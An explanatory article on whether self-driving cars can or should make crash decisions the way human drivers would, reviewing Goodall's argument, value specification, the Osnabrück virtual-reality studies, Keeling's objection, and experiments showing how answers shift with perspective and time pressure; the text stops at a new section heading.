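# Can self-driving cars be made to choose as human drivers would?

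## What it would mean for a car to choose as a human driver would

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver's continuous control. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers behave unpredictably, so the car sometimes cannot avoid a collision. The software then has to choose a manoeuvre, which affects who gets hurt. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawmakers have argued since the early 2010s about how it should choose. One common proposal is that the car should do what a human driver would do, but its proponents often mean different things by this and have different humans in mind.

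For example, a child might step out 12 metres in front of a car on a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h, with a van parked on the right and another car approaching in the opposite lane. The driver could brake and stay in lane, probably hitting the child, brake and steer into the van, or brake and steer into the path of the oncoming car.

At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres in a second, so a driver who needs one second to react reaches the child before braking at all. If the software needs only 0.2 seconds and the brakes cut the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second, a self-driving car that stays in its lane still hits the child, but at about 24 km/h. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, quotes crash research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

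Another difference is that a human driver decides on the spot, while the car's decision follows from logic that programmers wrote "months or years ago" (Goodall 2014, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*). Davnall, following the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, argues that this difference matters morally. The law shows some leniency to a driver who had no time to think, but designers have plenty of time, and their choice applies to every car built to their design.

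### Goodall's argument

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated car should crash when he wrote his 2014 paper on the subject. He made three claims in it, and much of the later debate is about one or another of them.

Goodall first claims that automated cars will crash even if their sensors and software work perfectly. For example, a car may be waiting at a red light with other vehicles on every side when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. No algorithm can get the car out of the way.

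Goodall then argues that some of the decisions before a crash are moral ones. In one example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash in the unlikely event that the bus corrects its course, but otherwise causes a worse collision than hitting it head-on. Better sensors would make the probabilities more accurate, but they would not settle how much extra danger to the people on the bus is justified by a chance of avoiding a crash.

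The last claim is that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. Goodall considers three approaches. Written rules fail because computers apply them literally. A ban on harming people, for example, would forbid hard braking, which can cause whiplash. A car told to minimise total damage, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, would aim for the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise people for protecting themselves. A learning system removes the need to write morals down, but it may copy how people behave instead of what they believe is right. A frightened driver might shove a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a system that learnt from him would learn to do the same.

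Goodall's own proposal combines these methods in stages. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would first agree on open rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. The car would brake and evade wherever the rules did not settle what to do. Machine learning would later fill the gaps, using scores that people gave to possible actions without the time pressure of a real crash. Finally, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

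### Three senses of "reproduce"

The phrase "as a human driver would" can refer to three different aims, and Goodall's warning about learning systems depends on distinguishing them. A researcher may want a model that predicts the manoeuvre a driver is likely to make in each situation, and would judge it by its accuracy on drivers whose choices were not in its data. An engineer may want the car to imitate drivers by making the manoeuvre a driver would have made. A designer may want the car to do what people approve of when they are given a description of the case and asked what the car should do.

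What drivers do can differ greatly from what they later think was right. In an example with invented numbers for the child and the van, 55 of 100 drivers brake in lane too late, 30 jerk the wheel towards the oncoming car, and 15 freeze. The next day, 70 of the 100 say the right thing would have been to steer into the van and accept some risk to themselves.

A model that forecasts 55, 30 and 15 is an excellent predictor, but it contains no information about what anyone should do. Imitating the drivers also requires deciding how to imitate them. The car could always brake in lane, as most drivers did, or it could vary its manoeuvre in the same proportions as the drivers and so do nothing in 15 emergencies out of 100. If it also copied their timing, it would wait most of a second unnecessarily. A car that did what people approve of would hit the van, which none of the hundred drivers did.

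A group in Osnabrück has reported that simple models predict drivers' choices well. Such findings describe how drivers behave, but they don't establish whether a car ought to behave the same way.

### Whose choices form the baseline

Every one of these aims also needs a baseline, meaning the human behaviour or judgement against which someone compares the car's choice. Five candidates recur in the literature:

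- The average driver's behaviour appeals to people who want a car that others on the road can anticipate, and recordings of ordinary traffic supply plenty of data on it.
- The snap choice freed of slips is what a person picks within a few seconds, once researchers have set aside mistakes such as turning the wrong way. Its attraction is that it comes from the kind of situation the car will face. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, quotes the argument that an ethical system for a given context should rest on human decisions from that same context.
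- The considered judgement of the public gives a say, and time to think, to the people who will bear the risk. Reed Mobility (2023) favours a version of this under the name "ethical goal functions", which describe society's expectations of the car mathematically.
- The judgement of experts draws on knowledge of vehicles, law and ethics that most drivers lack. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts' reasons ranged from the duty to follow traffic rules to the need to avoid over-caution that disrupts traffic.
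- The careful driver of the law, whom British law describes as careful and competent, suits regulators, because it asks for good driving and not merely typical driving.

The choice of baseline can affect the car's speed before an emergency as well as its final manoeuvre. A careful driver might have passed the parked van at 30 km/h. At that speed, a self-driving car with the reaction time and brakes assumed above would have stopped in about 6 metres, well short of the child.

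### Fast and slow moral judgement

Whether a car should copy drivers' snap choices or their considered judgements matters only if the two differ. The main psychological reason to expect a difference comes from research on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In the "switch" case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, the only way to save the five is to throw a person in front of the trolley. Most people would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, but only a small minority would in the push case. Both are forced-choice dilemmas, in which harm is certain and the subject has to choose between two outcomes.

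In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they responded to such dilemmas. Dilemmas like the push case produced more activity in regions that researchers at the time linked to emotion, and dilemmas like the switch case produced more in regions linked to working memory. Greene's explanation is that a fast, automatic emotional response against harming someone at close quarters competes with slower, controlled reasoning that favours saving the larger number. If he is right, a person with one second to act should lean towards the emotional response.

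Cushman (2013) objected that both processes must involve emotion as well as information, and distinguished them differently. One process assigns value directly to actions, based on how those actions have turned out in the past. The other works out the likely outcomes and assigns value to those. Pushing people usually ends badly, so the push itself carries a negative value, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. This account also helps to explain omission bias, the tendency to leave things as they are when acting would be no worse. Doing nothing gives the first process very little to evaluate, so people judge it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. Similarly, staying in lane can feel to a driver like no choice, whereas turning the wheel towards someone is plainly an act.

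The evidence for the two processes is weaker than their fame suggests. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that researchers usually infer the process from the answer. They assume that anyone who acts to save the five reasoned about consequences, and that anyone who does nothing followed a prohibition. Someone who answered at random or by mistake would also be classified in one of these two ways. Quinlan and Cohen add that the 2001 study found brain differences between types of dilemma, but gave no imaging evidence of a difference between people who chose to act and people who did not.

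Experiments on hurried judgement have also had mixed results. In the 2016 experiment in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered dilemmas under time pressure and 559 answered after a delay. The hurried group chose the option that saved more people in 48.6% of cases and the delayed group in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. Other experiments have found that people make such choices less often during a demanding mental task, and *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, from 2025, describes the question as still debated. Nobody can therefore assume that a driver's snap choice differs from considered judgement in a known direction. Experimenters have to measure any difference, preferably in conditions that resemble driving.

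### Value specification

Whatever baseline a designer prefers, somebody has to turn it into instructions. Value specification means stating what a machine should aim at, and how it should trade one aim against another, in a form the machine can use. Goodall offered a primitive example, a formula that scores each possible path of the car:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is a path with its possible outcomes, P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes that path, and s(x) is the severity of that outcome. The car takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity function was the hardest part morally.

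The emergency with the van shows why. Suppose braking in lane has a 90% chance of injuring the child, and the designer rates that injury's severity at 10. Braking then scores 0.9 × 10, or 9. Steering into the van has an 80% chance of injuring the passenger, with a severity of 6, and a 20% chance of a skid that injures the child instead. Steering scores 4.8 plus 2, or 6.8, which is lower, so the car steers into the van. If the designer also rates the passenger's injury at 10, steering scores 10 and the car brakes in lane towards the child, even though the sensor readings are the same.

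A realistic specification is much longer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, comfort and effects on people outside the car, along with many parties whose interests deserve some weight. Leaving an item out makes the software indifferent to it. The paper also examines published reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. Nine of them could be used to compare crashing halfway through a trip with never leaving the parking space, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. None set a safety standard higher than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research systems, one of them for a racing game, and their designers presumably didn't intend these preferences, but the weights they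 chose implied them.

A designer might hope to avoid such weights with a simple rule that the car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as possible. Davnall makes a strong physical case for this rule. Tyres have limited grip, and steering and braking both use it, so a car that swerves slows less and is more likely to skid. A skidding or spinning car may also take the impact on its side. In figures Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% from the front and 25% from the side. Pedestrians can also anticipate straight-line braking more easily. Davnall limits the argument to cases with one moving vehicle and treats an oncoming truck as a harder problem.

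The rule is still a value specification. It puts a controlled, slow impact above everything else, so the car does the same thing whether one person or five people stand ahead of it. Davnall defends this by arguing that sensors cannot reliably count people who stand behind one another, and that a car that ranked people by their status or record would need intrusive data and would make their right to life conditional. Those are reasons for adopting one set of values, and a designer who gave more weight to the number of people at risk could reject them. In the street with the van, the rule leaves most of the risk with the child and very little with the passenger.

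The rule has some public support. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 survey paper, reports that respondents preferred a car that stays in its lane and makes an emergency stop by default, whether or not this gives the best result. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) explicitly treated "maintain course" as an ethical framework, which they called Kantian, alongside a utilitarian framework that minimises casualties. When they trained the utilitarian version on human preferences, it matched the casualty-minimising answer in only 42.5% of test scenarios, and in about half of all scenarios it chose self-sacrifice instead. The preferences came from just two people, so the result is weak evidence about the public, but it illustrates how a car that learns its aim from people can behave differently from one given a written aim.

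Ordinary settings need the same kind of decision. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats how sharply a car brakes, how much distance it keeps and how it passes cyclists as moral choices about who bears risk, and as more important than rare dilemmas. The speed at which a car passes a parked van is another such choice, because a faster car saves time but needs more distance to stop if a child steps out.

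## The Osnabrück virtual reality experiment: predicting which obstacle a driver spares

Before a car can copy the choices drivers make in an emergency, someone has to find out what those choices are, and nobody can stage real collisions to do it. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) at Osnabrück University in Germany put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car, made a collision unavoidable and recorded which of two obstacles they hit. They reported that a simple formula could predict most of the choices, and they recommended such formulas for self-driving cars. The prediction holds up fairly well for the choices they tested. A philosopher objected to the recommendation about five months later.

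### The driving task

Participants wore a virtual reality headset and headphones and travelled down a two-lane suburban road towards a wall of fog. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the keyboard's arrow keys but could not brake. The keys stopped working about 15 metres before impact, so that nobody could avoid the choice by zigzagging down the middle of the road. The screen went black just before the collision.

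Drivers had 4 seconds between seeing the obstacles and losing control of the car in the slow condition, and 1 second in the fast condition. A rising tone indicated how much time was left.

The experiment used 17 obstacles, including inanimate objects, animals, single humans, and groups of humans and animals. An empty lane was added as an eighteenth option to help detect mistakes. These 18 options make 153 possible pairs, too many to show one person because long sessions in a headset cause nausea. Each participant therefore saw only nine pairs in each condition, and the researchers pooled everyone's choices.

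The 105 participants, 76 men and 29 women, were mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers dropped one who had partly misunderstood the task and three whose choices contradicted the model's prediction in more than half of their trials. The other 101 supplied 909 trials per condition.

### Three models of the same choices

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. It adds up weighted facts about a case to get a score, X, and converts the score into a probability:

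$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-X}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Software finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. "Left" means the driver ends up in the left lane and hits whatever is there.

Sütfeld and colleagues compared three models of this type. Each had one weight for any general preference between the lanes and another for the lane the car started in. The starting-lane weight would reveal any omission bias.

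The pairing model has 155 parameters, including a separate weight for each of the 153 pairs of obstacles. It assigns no value to individual obstacles. Each weight reflects how often drivers spared one obstacle when it appeared opposite the other, such as the boy opposite the woman or the dog opposite the goat.

The obstacle model is a value-of-life model. It gives every obstacle one number and predicts that the driver will probably spare the one with the higher number. Its score is

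$$X = v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{left}} + \text{starting-lane term} + \text{lane-preference term}$$

where v is the value of the obstacle in that lane. With 18 values and two lane terms, it has 20 parameters.

The cluster model has only seven parameters because it gives one value to each category: empty lane, object, animal, human, and group. It therefore treats a boy and a man as equal.

In the slow condition, the obstacle model gave the boy a value of 2.76 and the man a value of 2.12. If the boy is in the right lane and the man is in the left, the score without the two lane terms is 2.76 − 2.12, or 0.64. The formula then gives a 65.5% probability that the driver goes left, sparing the boy and hitting the man.

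The difference between two values measures how reliably drivers spared one obstacle rather than the other, not how much more they thought it was worth. If almost everybody spares a man rather than a dog, the difference between the man's value and the dog's will be large, whether drivers think the man is worth two dogs or a thousand. Adding 10 to every value would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the ratio of 2.76 to 2.12 means nothing.

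To test the models, the researchers split the data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and predicted the choices in the tenth. They repeated this for every part. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |
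| Cluster without the two lane terms | 5 | 86.4% | 82.3% |

Sütfeld and colleagues had expected the obstacle model to do as well as the pairing model, and it did slightly better. They had also expected it to beat the cluster model, because they thought differences within a category, such as age, would matter. But the cluster model scored better in both conditions on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

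### What a single second does to the choices

The researchers used trials with one empty lane to estimate how often drivers made mistakes. A driver who hit the only obstacle on the road had presumably pressed the wrong key. This happened in 2.8% of these trials when drivers had 4 seconds to choose and in 12.0% when they had 1 second.

Slips limit how accurate any model can be. If slips are as common in the other trials as in those with an empty lane, a model that always identified the obstacle a driver meant to spare would predict the actual outcome correctly 97.2% of the time in the slow condition and 88.0% in the fast one. That is a drop of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the obstacle model, so slips could account for most of the obstacle model's lost accuracy.

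The range of the values also shrank by half under time pressure. Slips alone could have a similar effect, even if hurried drivers still cared as much about the difference between a person and a traffic cone. Suppose 99% of drivers mean to spare the person. With a slip rate of 2.8%, about 96% do so, which corresponds to a gap of 3.2 between the two values in the formula. With a slip rate of 12%, only 87% do so, and the gap falls to 1.9. Sütfeld and colleagues found that the values differed significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.037), but acknowledged that their data could not show whether the judgements themselves had become less clear.

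The Osnabrück drivers knew that a choice was coming and had only to press a key. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes another experiment, with 32 people in a driving simulator, in which drivers had 2 seconds and poor visibility. Only 62.5% of those who could have steered around five pedestrians into an empty path did so. The others almost certainly did not want to hit five people, so a car that imitated drivers in real emergencies would copy many actions that don't reflect what the drivers valued.

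Drivers changed lanes more often in the fast condition (1.04 times per trial) than in the slow one (0.82). The omission bias appeared only in the slow condition, and it was small even there. Its fitted size of 0.47 implies that a driver facing two obstacles of the same category would stay in lane about 62% of the time. The bias made no practical difference when one obstacle was a person and the other an object.

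This result fits poorly with the theories of fast and slow judgement. If staying in lane counts as following a rule against doing harm, Greene's account predicts that people will do it less often when they have more time, but here they did it more often. Sütfeld and colleagues suggested that such theories may not cover the 1-second condition, because it tests pure intuition, whereas people in most earlier experiments took 8 seconds or longer. A small bias is also harder to detect when one choice in eight is a mistake.

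### How far the choices "can be modelled"

Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that one-dimensional models can adequately capture ethical decisions of this kind. Much of the 91.6% accuracy comes from easy cases, which weakens its support for that conclusion. The model in the last row of the table uses only five categories, yet it was right 86.4% of the time in the slow condition. A rule that ranks people above animals and animals above objects accounts for most of the correct predictions.

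The model predicts much less accurately in the hard cases, where people hesitate or disagree. If drivers really do spare the boy over the man 65.5% of the time, even the best possible guess will be wrong in about a third of such cases.

The comparison with the pairing model was also a less demanding test than it looks. The 909 trials were spread over 153 pairs, so each pair came up about six times. Six choices are too few to estimate a preference reliably, so the pairing model partly fitted noise and predicted new trials worse. The result shows that the simpler model predicted better with a small dataset, but it doesn't settle whether people really use a single scale of value.

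One result hinted that a single value for each obstacle might not explain drivers' choices. In the slow condition, the pairing model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No set of three numbers can reproduce this circular ranking. With so few trials, however, it may well be due to chance. If a coin toss decided each of the three pairs, a circular ranking would occur a quarter of the time.

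The obstacle model gave men a slightly higher value than women and predicted that drivers would spare the man in 58% of trials that paired the two. Drivers spared him in one of the five such trials in the slow condition and four of the seven in the fast condition. Sütfeld and colleagues rightly drew no strong conclusion from such small numbers.

Pooling the data also hides how much drivers differ from one another, which matters more for the design of a car. A figure of 65.5% might mean that every driver has a weak preference and spares the boy over the man two times in three, or that two thirds of drivers would always spare the boy and one third would always spare the man. In the second case, any fixed choice by the car goes against the firm view of one group. Nine trials per person could not distinguish these possibilities, and the analysis did not address the question.

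Dropping the three people who mostly contradicted the model also removed some disagreement from the data, which is a reason to avoid doing so in a study of how far people agree. The effect on accuracy was probably modest. Even if the model had been wrong about all 27 of their slow trials, its accuracy would have been about 89%.

A later experiment by the same group (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, *How does the method change what we measure?*, 2019) used many more pairs of humans and modelled each participant separately. Participants spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%, with little difference between virtual reality and text. Age does matter when the choice is between two people, but the first experiment was too small to show it. Participants differed considerably in how much weight they gave to age.

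Much larger datasets have shown the limits of value-of-life models more directly. The Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should kill, collected about 40 million decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared simple models of these decisions with a neural network, a flexible learning system that could fit any pattern in the data. The simple models did very well at the sample sizes of a large laboratory experiment, and the network did better only with more than about 100,000 decisions. The Osnabrück experiment, with 909 trials per condition, was too small to reveal what its simple models missed.

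In their longer paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the same researchers tested a model that gives each character a single value on 15.2 million decisions. It predicted 71.9% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% for the network. Adding fixed penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised the simpler model's accuracy to 75.6%.

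Some of the remaining errors were large. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in front of the car while a cat crossed legally in the other lane. Agrawal and colleagues found that 78% of players spared the woman, but their model predicted 41%, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Players seemed to apply a separate principle that people come before animals.

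Adding up values also failed in another way. If the same adult is added to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman, the adult's value cancels out, so players' choices should stay the same. They changed only when the girl's side was crossing illegally. Players then penalised the girl and the adult together more than the girl alone, apparently because they excused a child who broke the rules, but not when she was with an adult who should have known better. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new experiment, and three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant.

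With enough added principles, the simple model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%, which is about as well as the best available method can do. Even someone who knew the majority's answer to every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time. The remaining errors arise mostly because players disagreed with one another, and a model that outputs a single choice for each dilemma cannot match them all.

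### Groups, pavements and the driver's own life

The first Osnabrück experiment gave little evidence about numbers of people and none about risk to the driver. A second one covered both. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, tested 216 people at the university, the city hall and a vehicle inspection centre, and analysed the choices of 189. Of the other 27, 15 stopped early because of nausea or discomfort with the task, and 12 failed the training too often. The average age was 24.

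The simulated car travelled at a constant 36 km/h, and drivers again had 4 seconds to choose a lane. All the virtual people were male so that gender would not affect the results. Every driver faced the full set of dilemmas, which also let the researchers check whether each one chose consistently.

When one man stood in one lane and a group in the other, nearly all of the 189 drivers spared the group, so a designer would have little disagreement to resolve. Only 7 hit the group when it had two men, 12 when it had four, and 7 when it had six.

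Drivers also spared the younger person in each pairing of a child, an adult and an old man. To test whether this was because a child is shorter than an adult, the researchers added a kneeling man as tall as the child. Drivers still spared the child, so height did not explain their choice, although they preferred to spare a kneeling man over a standing one.

A third set of dilemmas placed one man on the pavement and between two and seven people on the road. Standing on the pavement protected him only slightly, although the researchers had expected drivers to spare someone who had not accepted the risks of stepping into traffic. Most drivers mounted the pavement even to save two people, and the best-fitting curve for how often they did so levelled off once there were three or more on the road. When children stood on the road and adults on the pavement, most drivers still spared the children.

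In the last set, one lane led off a cliff and two to seven men stood in the other. The best-fitting curve for the whole sample put the turning point between four and five people. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* reports that 70% of drivers chose the cliff to save five to seven people. Individual drivers were quite consistent. Changing 5.2% of the choices would have made every driver follow a personal threshold, driving into any group below a certain size and off the cliff for any larger one. But the thresholds differed widely. About half of the drivers were willing to go over the cliff even for the smallest groups, while others stayed on the road however many men stood there. Pooling the choices can hide this kind of disagreement between consistent individuals.

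The cliff results call for some caution, because participants risked nothing by driving off a virtual cliff. Some also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anybody. They had driven into the group to stop the car before the drop, expecting to cause injuries but save their own lives. Faulhaber and colleagues noted that this might explain some of the behaviour in front of large groups.

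They described the drivers as largely utilitarian, meaning that they acted to produce the best total outcome. The choices alone don't establish this. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) analysed the same 189 people and pointed out that most moral theories recommend steering a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Someone who respects individual rights can accept redirecting a danger that already exists. Many opponents of utilitarianism would therefore also spare the larger group.

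### Keeling's objection

Sütfeld and colleagues had argued that moral judgement depends heavily on context, so an ethical system for cars should rest on human decisions made in the same context. The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) attacked both parts of this argument in a commentary also titled *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. He began with the step from psychology to ethics. Experiments show that people's intuitions about harm change with the circumstances, but Sütfeld and colleagues went on to say that our ethical intuitions contain no ground truth independent of context. Keeling read this as particularism, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every case. He objected that people's intuitions could vary even if a general principle were correct, because some of the intuitions could be wrong.

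In a second objection, Keeling grants particularism for the sake of argument and asks how the experiment could then show what a car ought to do. One possibility is that the researchers inferred this directly from what drivers do, which is invalid because behaviour isn't right just because people engage in it. The other is that they think people's snap judgements in similar collisions determine the right action. That assumption would make the inference valid, but it is a moral claim that needs a defence.

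Keeling doubted that a good defence existed. Critical thinking breaks down under the pressure of a collision, so we can reasonably expect better decisions from designers. Keeling suggested that designers start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could reasonably agree on.

Keeling also rejected the suggestion that the car could begin with drivers' snap judgements and improve by learning. An engineer who wanted a car to make good decisions under uncertainty would start from the best theory of rational choice, not from the habits of ordinary drivers, and Keeling saw no reason to treat morality differently.

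### What the 2018 reply gave up and what it kept

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, answered Keeling's first objection by narrowing their claim. They had argued only that anyone who wants to measure people's moral intuitions about driving should do so in conditions that resemble driving. This point about method holds whether or not general moral principles exist, so it largely meets the objection.

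The researchers replied to the concern about snap judgements that the fast and slow conditions had given similar results. They also argued that drivers with 4 seconds had agreed with one another too much for their critical thinking to have broken down. This is less convincing, because sparing a person instead of an object takes no critical thinking, and choices of that sort produced most of the agreement.

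The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which concluded from the inconsistent fast choices that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly" and that algorithms might do better. That is close to Keeling's view. The original paper added that drivers usually get less than 1 second in such an emergency. If a car's ethics should come from decisions made in a similar context, the 1-second choices are more relevant, but the high accuracy came from the 4-second choices.

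In their reply, Sütfeld and colleagues denied that cars should copy human behaviour without reflection. The measured values could be a starting point, and higher-level rules could then change them or exclude some factors to comply with the law or a moral theory. A value-of-life model suits this purpose because anyone can read and edit its numbers, which is much harder with a neural network.

The Osnabrück researchers also argued that moral theories alone were not enough to guide a car's choices. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and utilitarianism provides no objective scale of harm for a car to use. It might also direct the car towards a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, a problem Goodall had raised about motorcyclists. Experiments could show designers where a theory conflicts with public intuition, or draw attention to things theories tend to neglect, such as the value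 of animals.

Bergmann and colleagues, from the same university, had by then given a fuller account of how observation and theory might work together. They accepted that no experiment yields a moral conclusion by itself. They proposed using the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Some of those judgements come from experiments, and the principles can overrule them. Bergmann and colleagues also reported that in additional data from the first experiment, drivers' choices correlated strongly with what observers found acceptable. This finding is more relevant to what a car ought to do than the choices alone, since the observers were judging the behaviour, but it still shows only what people approve of.

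Keeling's second objection therefore succeeds against the original recommendation that models of ethics for cars should aim to match human decisions. It does not refute the weaker proposal in the reply, but under that proposal whoever writes the overriding rules makes the decisive moral choices. If a rule forbids the car to weigh age, as a German ethics commission has recommended, the designer must give the boy and the man the same value, and the car no longer reflects the 65.5% preference. The car would still match human drivers mainly in ranking people above animals and objects, which a designer could have written down without an experiment.

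Measured values would be more useful for comparisons that no simple rule settles. Sütfeld and colleagues gave the example of a car that must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Their experiment did not measure how drivers weigh such risks, because drivers were certain to hit whatever stood in the lane they chose.

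## How answers change with the seat, the time allowed and the person asked

A car can copy a person's answer only if that person has a consistent one. The drivers in the 2017 Osnabrück experiment answered only as drivers, and nobody asked them what they would want as the pedestrian or after half a minute's thought. If the same person answers differently as a pedestrian, a designer has to decide which answer to build in.

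### Passenger, pedestrian or onlooker

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies, six online and one in a Danish laboratory. In the basic dilemma, a self-driving car with one passenger heads for one pedestrian on a crossing. It can carry on and kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a barrier and kill the passenger. Participants saw drawings of both outcomes and clicked on the one they thought the car should be programmed to choose. Some had to imagine being the passenger, some the pedestrian, and the rest an observer. Some had five seconds to answer and others had 30.

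The first study recruited 807 Americans. People given less time to answer chose to kill the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, compared with 36.5% for people given more time. The difference was smaller between people who imagined being the pedestrian (22.8%) and those who imagined being the passenger (32.4%). Most people in the passenger group therefore chose their own death over the pedestrian's.

Frank and colleagues give their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 21.5% corresponds to odds of 0.27 and 36.5% to odds of 0.57. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.48, or 0.44 after adjusting for age, sex and driving habits. A ratio of 1 would mean that time made no difference. The ratio for the passenger's seat compared with the pedestrian's was 1.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.65, which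 only just excludes 1, the value for no effect.

The effect of time in this study is less certain than it looks. The survey software let people exceed the time limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less, almost a quarter of the sample in all. This left only people who had chosen to take their time in the unhurried group. People often take longer over choices they find hard, so this group's answers might have been closer to an even split whatever the limit.

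Later studies changed one detail at a time. When the car was already heading for the barrier and had to swerve to hit the pedestrian, answers hardly changed, and there was no sign of omission bias. Adding a second passenger nearly doubled the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian (odds ratio 1.93). Another study moved the passenger from the front left seat, the driver's usual place, to the back. Neither picture showed anyone driving or a steering wheel. Among people who imagined being the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9% with the move. Across all the positions people were asked to imagine, the odds ratio was 2.23. Frank and colleagues think people held the passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

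The laboratory study provides the most direct evidence on whether a person's answers are consistent. Its 128 participants each judged 28 dilemmas from all three positions, with varying numbers of people at risk. The software enforced the time limits, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. The table shows how often participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrians, as a share of all answers.

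| Imagined position | Under 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

The same people judged the same dilemmas from each perspective, so the gap between the top and bottom rows shows that at least 15% of the unhurried answers and 23% of the hurried ones changed between the pedestrian's perspective and the passenger's. Some of these changes may be play-acting, since people who have just answered as observers may take an instruction to imagine being the passenger as a request to speak up for passengers.

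Other features of the dilemma had larger effects than hurry, which had an odds ratio of 0.71. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 4.59 times as high with four passengers instead of one, 3.63 times as high when a pedestrian crossed on a red light, and 2.87 times as high when people answered from the passenger's seat. The margin of error for hurry is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat 10,752 decisions by 128 people as independent.

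Not every study has found an effect of the seat. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey of 406 people who saw drawings from one of the three viewpoints and could answer "no preference". They preferred swerving to spare the pedestrians in 63.3% of answers from the passenger's viewpoint and 63.5% from the pedestrian's. The paper suggests as a possible reason that still pictures are less involving than virtual reality, but Frank and colleagues found an effect using still pictures.

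A better explanation may be how much danger people think they are in. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people virtual reality scenes in which a car had to endanger either its two occupants or two pedestrians. When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was a parked van, they estimated a 99% probability that people would choose to endanger the occupants, and viewpoint made no difference. When the alternative was a cliff, the probability fell to 53% and answers depended on viewpoint. The odds of choosing to send the car over the edge were about five times as high for observers as for passengers. If the people in the 406-person survey thought they would survive the swerve, they had little reason to protect themselves.

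Asking only onlookers does not give a neutral answer either. In Frank and colleagues' pooled online studies, observers answered much like passengers, perhaps because most of the observers used cars often. Kallioinen and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the choice was between endangering children and a larger group of adults, observers who chose to endanger the adults averaged 36, compared with more than 55 for people who imagined standing in either group.

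### Approving of a car and buying it

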